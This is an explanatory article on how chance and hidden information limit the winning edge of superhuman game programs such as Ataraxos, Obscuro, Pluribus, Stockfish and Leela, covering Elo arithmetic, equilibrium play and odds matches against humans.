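# How much advantage strong game-playing agents keep under chance and hidden information

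## Chance, hidden information and how an edge is measured

Computer programs now beat the best human players at many board and card games, but the share of games they win varies widely from one game to another. A modern chess engine almost never loses to a person. Programs lose more often in Stratego, a board war game in which each side conceals the ranks of its pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program Ataraxos won fifteen games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history. Poker programs that steadily win money from professionals still often lose single hands.

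Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning that every player sees the whole state of the game and all past moves. It also involves no chance, so more calculation could in principle reveal anything a player fails to foresee. In Stratego and poker, the result depends partly on things that a player can't see or that no one controls. The stronger player's edge is how much better than an even result they do on average. How much of that edge remains under chance and hidden information is also relevant outside games. Sokota and colleagues name financial markets, military conflict and negotiation as settings where some parties know things that others do not, and an AI that tried to bring about particular outcomes in the world would be working in such settings.

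### Where the uncertainty comes from

Chance covers events that no player chooses, such as a dice roll or a shuffle. Hidden information is something that one player knows and another does not. A game can have either, both or neither, and Robbins, in *The Games AIs Play*, a review of game-playing programs, sorts fifteen games along these lines among others. Some of them fall out like this:

| | Nothing hidden | Hidden information |
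|---|---|---|
| No chance | chess, Go | Stratego, Diplomacy |
| Chance | backgammon | poker |

In backgammon both players see every piece on the board and every roll once it lands, but neither knows the next roll. A player can still work out the best move, at least in principle, by averaging over the possible rolls, although the actual rolls may make that move turn out badly. It is still the best move even if the opponent knows it is coming.

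Stratego has no dice, but each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, and opponents learn a piece's rank only when it fights. Sokota and colleagues count more than 10^33 possible arrangements. Unlike the result of a future dice roll, the hidden ranks are already fixed and the opponent knows them. The opponent's moves therefore give some of them away, though the opponent can also move to mislead. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the circular reasoning that results. A player's right decision depends on what the opponent probably holds, which the player infers from the opponent's actions. But those actions depended on the opponent's guess about what the player holds, which was based on the player's own earlier actions.

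Poker combines chance and hidden information. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are then dealt face up between rounds of betting. A card is a matter of chance while it is in the deck, where nobody knows it, and becomes hidden information once it is in a player's hand. Little is hidden compared with Stratego, because there are only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but poker adds the luck of the deal. It is therefore not obvious in advance which of the two games should reduce a strong player's advantage more.

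Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, represent Rock-Paper-Scissors as an equivalent game in which one player moves first and keeps the choice secret, and the other then moves without knowing it. A game can combine simultaneous moves with ordinary concealment. In Generals.io, an online strategy game of armies on a grid, only the starting map is random, but Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify two sources of hidden information: a fog covers everything beyond a player's own territory and the squares next to it, and both players choose each move without seeing the other's.

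### How the programs play

Nearly all the strong programs in these games learn by self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, began by playing at random, with no record of human games. After each simulated hand, it checked how much better or worse its other options would have done, and it chose the better ones more often in later hands. Many repetitions of this process made it a strong player.

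During a game, a program searches by looking some number of moves ahead, estimating how good each resulting position is, and picking the move that leads to the best one. If each player always has five moves to choose from, looking one move ahead for each side gives 25 positions, and every further move multiplies that by five. Because the number of positions grows so quickly, programs cut the search short and rely on the estimates.

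This recipe fails when information is hidden, as Brown and Sandholm again show with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. All three options then have a value of zero, so the program may as well play Rock every time. An opponent who notices will play Paper every time. The search treats the value of a position as fixed, but that value depends on how the program plays in general. Newer programs handle this in various ways. Ataraxos, for example, has a second network, trained on its own games, that guesses the concealed pieces. The program samples several likely arrangements, plays out its candidate moves under each, and adjusts its choice accordingly.

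A player can avoid the weakness of always playing Rock by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the safe plan is to play each move with probability one third, and no opponent can beat it on average. This is a simple example of an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. That value is zero if the game is fair to both sides. Larger games with hidden information also need some mixing. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) built a program called Obscuro for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. They point out that an adversary who has learned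 a fixed plan from past games can exploit it easily, so a strong player has to randomize at least somewhat.

Stratego and Fog of War chess have no dice in their rules, but good players randomize their choices. Sokota and colleagues give this randomness as the reason that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, and as one reason for making their match twenty games long.

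### Measuring the edge

The simplest measure is the effective win rate, which counts a draw as half a win and divides the total by the number of games. Ataraxos's 15 wins and 4 draws in 20 games make 17 points, or 85%. The measure doesn't distinguish draws from an equal mix of wins and losses. A player who wins 75 games out of 100 and loses 25 has the same effective win rate as one who wins 50 and draws 50. Where draws are common, as they are between strong chess players, a player can therefore score well below 100% while losing very few games. Obscuro scored 80% against the top-ranked human at Fog of War chess with no draws, so it lost 20% of the games.

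An Elo gap expresses the same score as a difference in rating. Arpad Elo designed the system for chess, and many other games have taken it over. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Solving this for the rating gap gives D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)). The fraction E / (1 − E) is the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's, and it grows tenfold with every 400 points. For a score of 80%, the ratio is 4 to 1, the logarithm of 4 is about 0.602, and the gap is about 241 points. Zhang and Sandholm report the same figure for Obscuro's match.

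FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, works from a printed table instead, and the two methods part company at the top of the scale:

| Effective win rate | Ratio of scores | Elo gap by the formula | Elo gap in the FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 | 72 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 241 | 240 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 | 677 |

FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older handbook text, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables, which it is for most of the range. The two differ by 121 points at 99% because the table is based on Elo's assumption that a player's performances follow a normal curve, while the formula uses a logistic curve, which gives the weaker player better chances when the gap is very large. A perfect score does not correspond to any finite Elo gap under the formula. FIDE calls the gap indeterminate and enters 800 for convenience.

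Elo figures for lopsided matches are therefore somewhat unreliable. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds another 400 points under the formula, yet distinguishing the two scores takes several hundred games. Short matches give imprecise estimates even when the scores are less extreme. For 16 wins in 20 games, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%, or roughly 45 to 490 Elo points. This is enough to conclude that Obscuro was the better player, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

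The same rating gap in two games means the same expected score, but not necessarily the same difference in skill. Skill can't create a gap between two people betting on coin tosses, and in a game with a lot of luck, the ratings of all players, from beginner to champion, fall within a narrower range.

Poker needs a different unit, because the number of hands won is a poor measure of who is winning. A player can fold most hands at a small loss and still come out well ahead on the rest. Researchers count winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two bets that players must post before seeing any cards. Dividing by the big blind makes results comparable across different stakes. Moravčík and colleagues report that in the two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths per hand, and a professional would regard winning 50 as a sizable margin.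 The 750 is the average of the forced bets, which alternate between 1,000 and 500. For the six-player game, Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* describes 48 as a very high rate.

Such edges are tiny compared with what a player can win or lose in a single hand. In the format Moravčík and colleagues used, the big blind is 100 chips and each player starts every hand with 20,000. An edge of 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand is worth 5 chips a hand, so a player with that edge who loses a full stack needs an average of 4,000 hands to win it back.

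### What "superhuman" means

A superhuman program does better on average than the best human players, but it can still lose individual games. Zhang and Sandholm call Obscuro superhuman after a match in which it lost four of twenty games. Straka and colleagues use the word for an agent that won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games but lost 18 of 50 to one of the two highest-rated humans. Their definition requires first place in every weekly standing and under every recomputed rating, a winning record against opponents of every rating level, and a significant lead over each of the two strongest humans. In poker, the standard is money. Noam Brown, one of the two creators of Pluribus, told Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he considered its play superhuman because "it was making a lot of money" against humans.

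In games with chance or hidden information, an occasional loss, even to a very weak opponent, does not mean an agent is flawed. Zhang and Sandholm note that a player following an exact equilibrium strategy in Fog of War chess should sometimes lose to one that moves at random, because the random moves will occasionally be the right ones. Such losses appear to be rare, since Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against a random opponent. A program can also be superhuman, in that it beats every living player, and still be far from perfect play. Its record against humans does not show how far.

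### One game and many

Because the edge is an average, describing its size means giving both the stronger player's chance of winning a single game and how reliably that player comes out ahead over a long series.

An edge that looks small in a single game can be large over a long match. A player who wins 60% of games, with no draws, finishes ahead in a 101-game match about 98% of the time. In poker, it takes much longer to tell who is better. Moravčík and colleagues warn that the better player may lose a short match because of weaker cards or badly timed bluffs, and that even 80,000 hands may not show which of two players is better when their skill differs considerably.

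The arithmetic for long series also assumes that the games are independent and that the per-game edge stays constant, but people change how they play. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that he knew would not adapt to him, so Sokota and colleagues add a caveat to their significance test. A long series lets luck even out, but it also gives the weaker side time to learn. The size of the edge in one game is therefore a separate question from how much it shrinks or grows over many.

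## What theory predicts about the size of the edge

A simple model of chance is enough to calculate the edge in a single game and how quickly it grows over a series. The effect of hidden information is harder to express in one formula because it depends on how often the weaker player makes mistakes and how much risk the stronger player takes to exploit them.

### Mixing skill with coin flips

Suppose that a fair coin settles a fraction c of all games, and the stronger player wins each of the remaining games with probability p. Each side gets half of the coin's share, so the stronger player's win rate W is

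W = c/2 + (1 − c)p.

If a coin flip decides a share c of games, and the stronger player wins a fraction p of the rest, that player's overall win rate W satisfies W − 1/2 = (1 − c)(p − 1/2). The edge over an even result therefore shrinks in proportion to the share of games that skill decides. A player who would win 99% of games on skill alone wins 0.25 + 0.495 = 74.5% when a coin flip decides half of them. The player's Elo advantage falls from 798 points to 186.

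| Win rate on skill alone | Elo gap | Win rate when a coin settles half the games | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 55% | 35 |
| 80% | 241 | 65% | 108 |
| 99% | 798 | 74.5% | 186 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 74.95% | 190 |

If a fair coin decides a fraction c of games and skill decides the rest, then at c = 1/2 the coin halves a small rating gap but removes most of a large one. No level of skill can lift the win rate above 1 − c/2, which is 75% here, or a lead of 191 Elo points. A player who goes from winning 99% of the games decided by skill to winning 99.9% loses a tenth as many of them, but gains only 4 Elo points once the coin flips are included. A rating lead close to the ceiling is therefore a poor measure of how much better the stronger player is.

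The ceiling also means that Elo gaps no longer add up as they usually do. Cowan (2023), in *Paired comparisons for games of chance*, presents a rating system for the online card game Duelyst II and gives the example of the world chess champion, Cowan and a rock. If a coin flip decides half the games, the champion beats Cowan 75% of the time and Cowan beats the rock 75% of the time. Each win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points, and adding the two gaps predicts that the champion will beat the rock 90% of the time. The correct figure is still 75%, because the champion wins every game decided by chess but only half of those decided by the coin.

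In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) created the same mixture from real results by replacing a random half of the outcomes in a large chess database with coin flips, keeping the usual share of draws. They call the result "50%-chess" and use it to judge whether another game depends mostly on skill or on chance.

Luck also reduces the number of distinct skill levels in a game. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes a way to count them that Elias, Garfield and Gutschera proposed in a 2012 textbook on games. The count is the length of the longest possible line of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Chess might have a line of 10 to 15 players and Yahtzee, a dice game, only 2 or 3. These are rough guesses, but a calculation shows how much luck would account for the difference. If a coin toss decided three-quarters of chess games, a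 player would have to win 90% of the remaining games to win 60% overall. Each step in the line would then require a gap of 382 Elo points instead of 70, and the chess line would shrink to 2 or 3 players. If the coin decided more than 80% of games, no player could beat another 60% of the time.

### How repetition restores the edge

Let the stronger player gain m on average in each round, with a standard deviation of s. After n independent rounds the average total is nm, but the standard deviation of the total is only s√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. For large n the total roughly follows a normal curve, so

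chance of being ahead after n rounds ≈ Φ(m√n / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, the player who wins 74.5% of games gains an average of 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49 per game, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49²), or about 0.87. Over 25 games, m√n/s is about 2.81, which gives a 99.8% chance of finishing ahead. The exact binomial figure is 99.6%. A best-of-19 match is enough to restore the 99.0% chance of winning that the player had without the coin flips, and a best-of-25 match exceeds it.

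More luck takes many more games to overcome. If the coin decides nine games in ten, the same player wins 54.9% of single games and only about 69% of best-of-25 matches. Getting back to 99% takes roughly 560 games. The number rises so quickly because the chance of winning a match depends on the edge per game times the square root of the number of games, so an edge half the size needs about four times as many games.

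The formula can also be used to estimate a player's single-game win rate from their chance of being ahead after many games. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a press release about the 50%-chess research, a poker player one standard deviation better than the opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games after about a hundred. The wording is ambiguous, but if it means a 75% chance of being ahead, the better player wins only about 53% of single games.

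These calculations assume that the games are independent, which they are not if one side adapts during the match. If the results of any two games have a correlation of 0.1, the same approximation lowers the 74.5% player's chance of winning a 25-game series from 99.8% to about 94%. No number of games can raise it above about 96%, because luck that affects every game in the same direction does not average out.

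Players can also influence how much luck there is. When m is negative, a larger s moves the chance of finishing ahead closer to one half, so the weaker side does better by taking risks that increase s. If a favorite wins 84% of matches (m√n/s = 1) and the underdog can double the standard deviation without lowering their own average result, the favorite's chance falls to 69%. In the comments on sanxiyn's LessWrong post *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a reasonably strong Stratego player using high-variance strategies could beat a perfect opponent 10 to 20% of the time, though he hadn't played the game much. sanxiyn, who does play, agreed that experts could do it but said that novices can't beat experts.

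Obscuro also gambles. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game against the top-ranked human in which Obscuro, in a losing position, sent its queen around the board to attack the enemy king and left its own king exposed. The human could easily have defended or counterattacked but didn't see the queen coming, and Obscuro won.

### The value of a game

If a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees an average score of zero, which is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a value. In a game with no chance and no hidden information, such as chess, the value is a definite win, loss or draw, even if nobody knows which. Games with hidden information can also have values in between.

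Zhang and Sandholm analyze a Fog of War chess position with only the two kings left. This would be a draw in ordinary chess, but in Fog of War a player wins by capturing the enemy king, and may lose by moving next to a king they can't see. The black king is on a8 and the white king on c6, both players know this, and it is White's turn. White moves to b6 or c7 at random, and Black must reply without knowing which. If the white king is on b6, only b8 is safe, and if it is on c7, only a7 is safe. White therefore wins immediately half the time and keeps some advantage otherwise. The position is worth more than 1/2 to White on a scale from −1 to +1, which is an effective win rate above 75%.

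Black can lose this endgame without making a mistake. Skill doesn't help much, since a beginner who tossed a coin between a7 and b8 would do as well on that move as a perfect player.

### Where an equilibrium player's profit comes from

An equilibrium strategy guarantees only a minimum average result. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Every move breaks even against this strategy on average, so the equilibrium player gains no edge even over someone who always plays Rock.

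Dagon, another commenter on sanxiyn's post, adds a fourth move called "nothing", which loses to the other three. This is a dominated choice: Rock never does worse than "nothing", whatever the opponent plays, and usually does better. The equilibrium player ignores the new move and continues to mix the old ones evenly. If the opponent plays "nothing" with probability q, the equilibrium player's average gain is

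q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

The equilibrium player's entire advantage comes from the opponent's mistakes. If the opponent plays the useless move, "nothing", 10% of the time, the equilibrium player's effective win rate is 55%, an edge of 35 Elo points. For that win rate to reach 80%, the opponent would have to play "nothing" 60% of the time. The equilibrium player has no advantage over an opponent who has learned to avoid the move.

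Most games that people take seriously offer many more ways to go wrong. Someone who errs on 1% of decisions makes at least one error in 63% of games with a hundred decisions. An equilibrium strategy profits from any move that does worse than the alternatives against its mix, even if that move isn't dominated and would be good against a different opponent. Hidden information therefore doesn't impose the fixed ceiling that coin flips do. The edge can be anywhere from zero to nearly total, depending on how often the weaker player errs and how much each error reduces their expected result.

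### Safe play and exploitation

A player who spots a bias in the opponent's play can try to earn more than equilibrium play allows. Suppose the opponent plays Rock half of the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing Paper then gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But the opponent may notice, switch to Scissors and win every round. Always playing Paper therefore has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game.

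A player can compromise by choosing Paper with probability x and playing the equilibrium mix otherwise. This gains 0.25x against the biased opponent and loses x against one who has switched to Scissors. The possible loss is four times the possible gain, so the compromise is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below 20%. It also takes about 32 rounds for a Rock frequency of one half to differ from the expected one third by two standard errors. By then the opponent may have changed plans, or may have been setting a trap.

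Safe play can miss chances to exploit weak opponents. Zhang and Sandholm describe an endgame in which Obscuro has slightly less material than its opponent. It can sacrifice a rook and then choose at random between two bishop moves, one of which captures the king next turn. This wins half the time against anyone, so it is probably the best choice against a perfect opponent. Against a weak opponent, Obscuro would probably win without the sacrifice, which leaves it well behind if it fails. But Obscuro doesn't model its opponent, so it would make the same choice against both. Zhang and Sandholm accept that it may do worse against weak players than a program designed to exploit them.

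An experiment on Ataraxos shows that play suited to one opponent can do badly against others. Before each move, the program searches for an improvement on its trained strategy, with a penalty for straying too far from it. This search raised its rating from 2,095 without search to 2,218, but when Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733. They explain that the search had adapted to quirks of the network that plays both sides in its simulations, and other opponents don't share those quirks.

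### Upsets and compressed ratings

Even an equilibrium player sometimes guesses wrong. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a person picking moves at random beats the equilibrium player a third of the time, as often as an expert would. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, use this example to argue that a measure of luck should not count only dice and shuffles, since the outcome is random when both players mix evenly, even though the game has no chance events.

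Such upsets are rarer in larger games but still possible. In Fog of War chess, Black makes its first move before it can see any white piece. In 0.9% of its games against itself, Obscuro as Black moved the pawn in front of its queen two squares, which opens a diagonal to its king. If White has started by moving the c-pawn, the white queen can go to a4, out of Black's sight, and take the king next turn unless Black happens to block the way. Zhang and Sandholm think most of these quick defeats are probably part of optimal play, since "bluffs must sometimes get called". White has 20 possible first moves and then 23 second moves, so an opponent moving at random would find the right pair about once in 460 games. Since Obscuro makes the pawn move only 0.9% of the time, this exact sequence would beat it less than once in 50,000 games.

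When both players have to randomize a lot, the effect on ratings can be the same as that of coin flips. In a model game that Cloud and Laber call SkillRPS, each player chooses a number, which stands for skill, and a move in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The winner at Rock-Paper-Scissors gets a bonus added to their number, and the player with the higher total wins the game. Suppose the bonus is larger than any difference between the numbers and both players choose their moves at random. Skill then decides only the third of games in which the moves tie, and the player with the higher number wins 1/3 + (2/3)(1/2) = 2/3 of games. This is the coin-flip formula with c = 2/3 and p = 1.

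If three players always choose the numbers 3, 2 and 1 respectively, each beats the next two-thirds of the time, a gap of 120 Elo points. Adding the gaps puts the best player 241 points above the worst, which predicts a score of 80%, but the best player still wins only two-thirds of the games against the worst. Sokota and colleagues warn that this can happen in Stratego, where randomization can make the gap between two players smaller than their results against someone of intermediate strength would suggest. They consider Elo a useful but flawed measure of skill in Stratego.

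A rating also can't represent players who beat each other in a circle. Cowan gives an example in which each player has three strengths, and whoever is ahead on two of them wins. A player with strengths 3, 3 and 3 loses to one with 4, 4 and 1, who loses to one with 5, 2 and 2, who loses to the first. If all three play each other equally often, they get the same rating, even though every result is certain.

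### Effects that run the other way

Hidden information gives a machine more ways to outplay people. A player has to work out what the opponent is hiding and avoid giving away too much. Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, an average of about 17,000 according to Zhang and Sandholm. A human player has to rely on a few likely guesses.

Another test of Ataraxos shows the benefit of good inference. When Sokota and colleagues replaced its learned guesses about the hidden pieces with guesses suited to an opponent who moves at random, its rating fell from 2,218 to 2,148. A 70-point gap corresponds to a 60% score for the stronger version, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly and the true loss may be smaller.

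Bluffing also rewards skill. In one of Obscuro's games against itself, a white bishop captured on a square that Black was defending. Black couldn't see whether the white queen was protecting the bishop, and would have lost a queen by recapturing if it was. White could see the exact position and knew how little Black could see. This bluff would be impossible in ordinary chess, where Black could see whether the bishop was protected. A program that is better than people at inference and deception can have a larger edge in the part of the game that skill decides, which makes up for some of what it loses to randomness.

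Perfect information doesn't guarantee a large edge either. Tic-tac-toe is a draw if both sides play well, and most adults can learn to play it perfectly, after which a perfect program would score 50% against them. Chess may also be a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If the weaker player draws a share d of the games and the stronger player wins the others with probability p, the stronger player's effective win rate is d/2 + (1 − d)p, which is the coin-flip formula with draws in place of coin flips.

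Over a long match, however, draws hurt the stronger player less than coin flips do. A player who draws half of the games and wins 99% of the rest has an effective win rate of 74.5%, the same as in the coin-flip example. But the standard deviation per game is 0.51 instead of 0.87, because a draw never gives the weaker side a lucky win. The stronger player's chance of not being ahead after 25 games is less than one in a million, compared with 0.4% when a coin settles half of them.

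### What theory leaves to measurement

None of these formulas gives the numbers for a real game. In backgammon and poker, chance affects every game rather than deciding a fixed share of them like a coin flip, and handling it well is part of the skill. So c can only summarize the results.

Win rates alone can't show whether a weaker player's wins come from luck or from inconsistent play. Cowan shows that the same formula for win rates, a version of the one behind Elo, follows from two different assumptions. In one, each player always performs at the same level, and the worse performance sometimes wins through luck. In the other, the better performance always wins, but players are inconsistent.

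How much luck appears to reduce the stronger player's advantage also depends on the measure used, even for the same games. In Cloud and Laber's model, letting a coin settle half of the games halves the stronger player's edge but cuts the amount of variance that skill explains to a quarter of what it was.

Theory also doesn't predict how much randomness strong play needs in a particular game. Obscuro usually plays the move it rates highest and never chooses among more than three. It scored 70.2% when Zhang and Sandholm tested it against a version without these limits. Some randomness is necessary, but programs calculate move probabilities imperfectly, so following them too closely makes play worse.

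A win rate of 80 or 85% against the best humans could mean that luck prevents anyone from doing better, or that the program still has a lot to learn. Christiano argued in the comments on sanxiyn's post that even in games of perfect information, a program can be scaled up at least a hundredfold while its win rate against people stays between 60% and 99%. Improving the program further can show which explanation is right. If its win rate against the same opponents keeps rising, the earlier losses were due to the program and not to luck.

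## Matches in chess and Go, where nothing is hidden

In chess and Go, better programs turned close matches into near-certain wins. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ a year later. In the rematch it won two games, drew three and lost one, an effective win rate of 58%. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 without losing a game, and serious matches on even terms have been rare since.

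Go took longer, partly because a player has many more moves to choose from. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned both games from the rules alone, through self-play. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, it won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, a score of 57% with each draw counted as half a win. At Go it scored 61% against AlphaGo Zero, an improved AlphaGo. Go under modern rules has almost no draws, so although the two scores are similar, the losing program won 39% of the Go games and only 0.6% of the chess games.

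### How far ahead the engines are now

The highest chess rating any human has reached is 2882, according to FIDE (2021). Magnus Carlsen set the record in May 2014, according to Guinness World Records. Even he draws often against other grandmasters. During his longest unbeaten run he won 42 games and drew 83, which is an effective win rate of 67% if each draw counts as half a win.

Stefan Pohl (2026), who runs large tournaments between engines, rated a development version of Stockfish at 3876 in January 2026. That is 994 points above Carlsen's record rating, which gives the engine an expected score of 99.7% under the Elo formula. At his peak, Carlsen would draw about one game in 150 and lose the rest.

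This figure is only a rough guide, because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction within that list. Pohl anchors his list by fixing one version of Stockfish at 3854. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and warns that it has no realistic equivalent on the human scale. Connecting the two scales would take many games between people and top engines. Testers calibrated one engine list against human players in 2000, but a person who now scores half a point in 150 games provides very little information about the size of the gap.

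The rating gaps between engines also depend on how testers run and score the games. Pohl starts his games from openings that favor White, since engines of this strength would otherwise draw too often. In 120,000 games, White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping colors. Pohl publishes a second list that scores the two games together as a single win, draw or loss. The gap between the first and sixteenth engines is 209 points on the ordinary list and 519 on the paired one, based on the same games.

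An engine's rating also depends on the starting positions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 at Fischer Random, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 3829 at Chess324, a variant with fewer possible arrangements. Compared with Carlsen's 2882, those ratings would predict one draw in about 530 games at Fischer Random and one in about 120 at Chess324. All of these numbers put the engines far ahead of people, but by different margins.

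The engines are also still improving. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. Chessdom, a chess news site, describes Stockfish 13 as unbeatable in 2021 but puts it almost 200 points behind the version from four years later. Hardly any of this progress would be visible in games against people, because another 44 points would raise the expected score against a player rated 2882 only from 99.67% to 99.75%.

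A handicap, such as giving the engine less time, makes the difference measurable again. When the Stockfish developers released version 11, they estimated that it could play the human champion on equal terms with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. This estimate did not come from a match. There is more evidence for the other traditional handicap, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing.

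### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how many extra pieces an ordinary player needs to beat an engine. The blogger plays casually online, with a self-estimated strength of about 1100 on FIDE's scale, and faced Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. Without extra pieces, titotal has one chance in 1.3 million under the Elo formula.

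titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side in the board editor of Lichess, a free chess site, and played the site's strongest setting, which lets the engine think for one second per move and look up to 22 moves deep.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw, the rest lost |
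| Knight | a few | all lost |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided complications and traded pieces whenever possible. In the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so titotal began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30. Once both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, and titotal's lead had grown from 30% to 50%. The trades also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

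An extra rook helped far less. A rook starts the game blocked in a corner and is most useful near the end, so titotal had to play the opening on practically equal terms. By the time the rook could be used, Stockfish had usually made up most of the deficit.

The samples are small, so nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 56% to almost 100%, and two wins in four with almost any rate. But the difference between the queen and rook results is too large to be luck. At least for this player and this engine, the extra material needed to outweigh a gap of more than 2,400 rating points was somewhere between a rook and a queen.

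The same material would be worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who was rated about 2400 and broke even with students rated about 1800 when he gave them an extra knight. An 1800 player could do the same against a 1400, and a 1400 against an 1100. Kaufman thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points between average eight-year-olds, because both will soon lose pieces by accident. When titotal was a child, titotal's father used to win their games without his queen. Stockfish plays far better than the father did, but it couldn't win without its queen against titotal as an adult, because titotal had learned how to use the advantage.

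### Engines that play for mistakes

Stockfish isn't designed to play with pieces missing. Volunteers around Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, have trained special networks for these games, with much better results than Stockfish's. Kaufman runs these programs on his home computers, and people play them through Lichess.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the strictest test so far. In November 2025, seventeen players at a chess club played 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The players' ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71% with draws counted as half a win. In the 17 games against players with a master title, Leela won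 9, drew 5 and lost 3.

Every human who won scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which rates how closely a player's moves match an engine's choices. Some players who scored above 90% lost. Leela typically reduced its deficit gradually until one serious mistake by the human made the game close.

People do much worse against these programs when they have less time. Playing without a rook, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. Most of these games allowed three minutes a side plus two seconds per move. Leela's performance rating, the rating at which its score would be the expected result, was 2909 in these games, compared with 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games with the same handicap.

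In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, nearly all against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Players tried more than 400 of these slower games, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and no one else came close to an even score. In March Kaufman opened a new challenge in which Leela plays without both knights, which he considers a slightly larger handicap.

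These results seem to conflict with titotal's. With an extra queen, an amateur rated about 1100 beat Stockfish nine times in ten, whereas the Leela Chess Zero project says that people need to be near international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. Time accounts for some of the difference, since blitz players have a few seconds per move and titotal mentions no clock.

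The rest probably comes from how each engine models its opponent. An ordinary engine picks the move that does best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so it picks the one that keeps the deficit smallest. That may well be a quiet move or an exchange of pieces, which suits the human. An engine that models its opponent as fallible can instead choose a move that is slightly worse in theory but difficult to answer.

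Small differences in the error rate add up over a game. Suppose a player with an extra queen has a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each move. Over 40 moves, the chance of at least one serious mistake is 33%. If the engine avoids exchanges and stretches the game to 70 moves, the chance rises to about half. If it also raises the error rate to 3% by making the positions confusing, the chance is 88%. Leela's games in the queen-for-knight challenge fit this pattern. It often steered for closed positions where the human could find no easy way forward, and the players who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average.

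The English grandmaster Sadler makes the same point about Leela's "contempt" setting, which adjusts its play to a weaker opponent. He writes that in handicap games, finding the best move matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and the engine often has to sacrifice another pawn or two to get winning chances. Playing for the opponent's mistakes carries little risk because the engine's position is already lost in theory.

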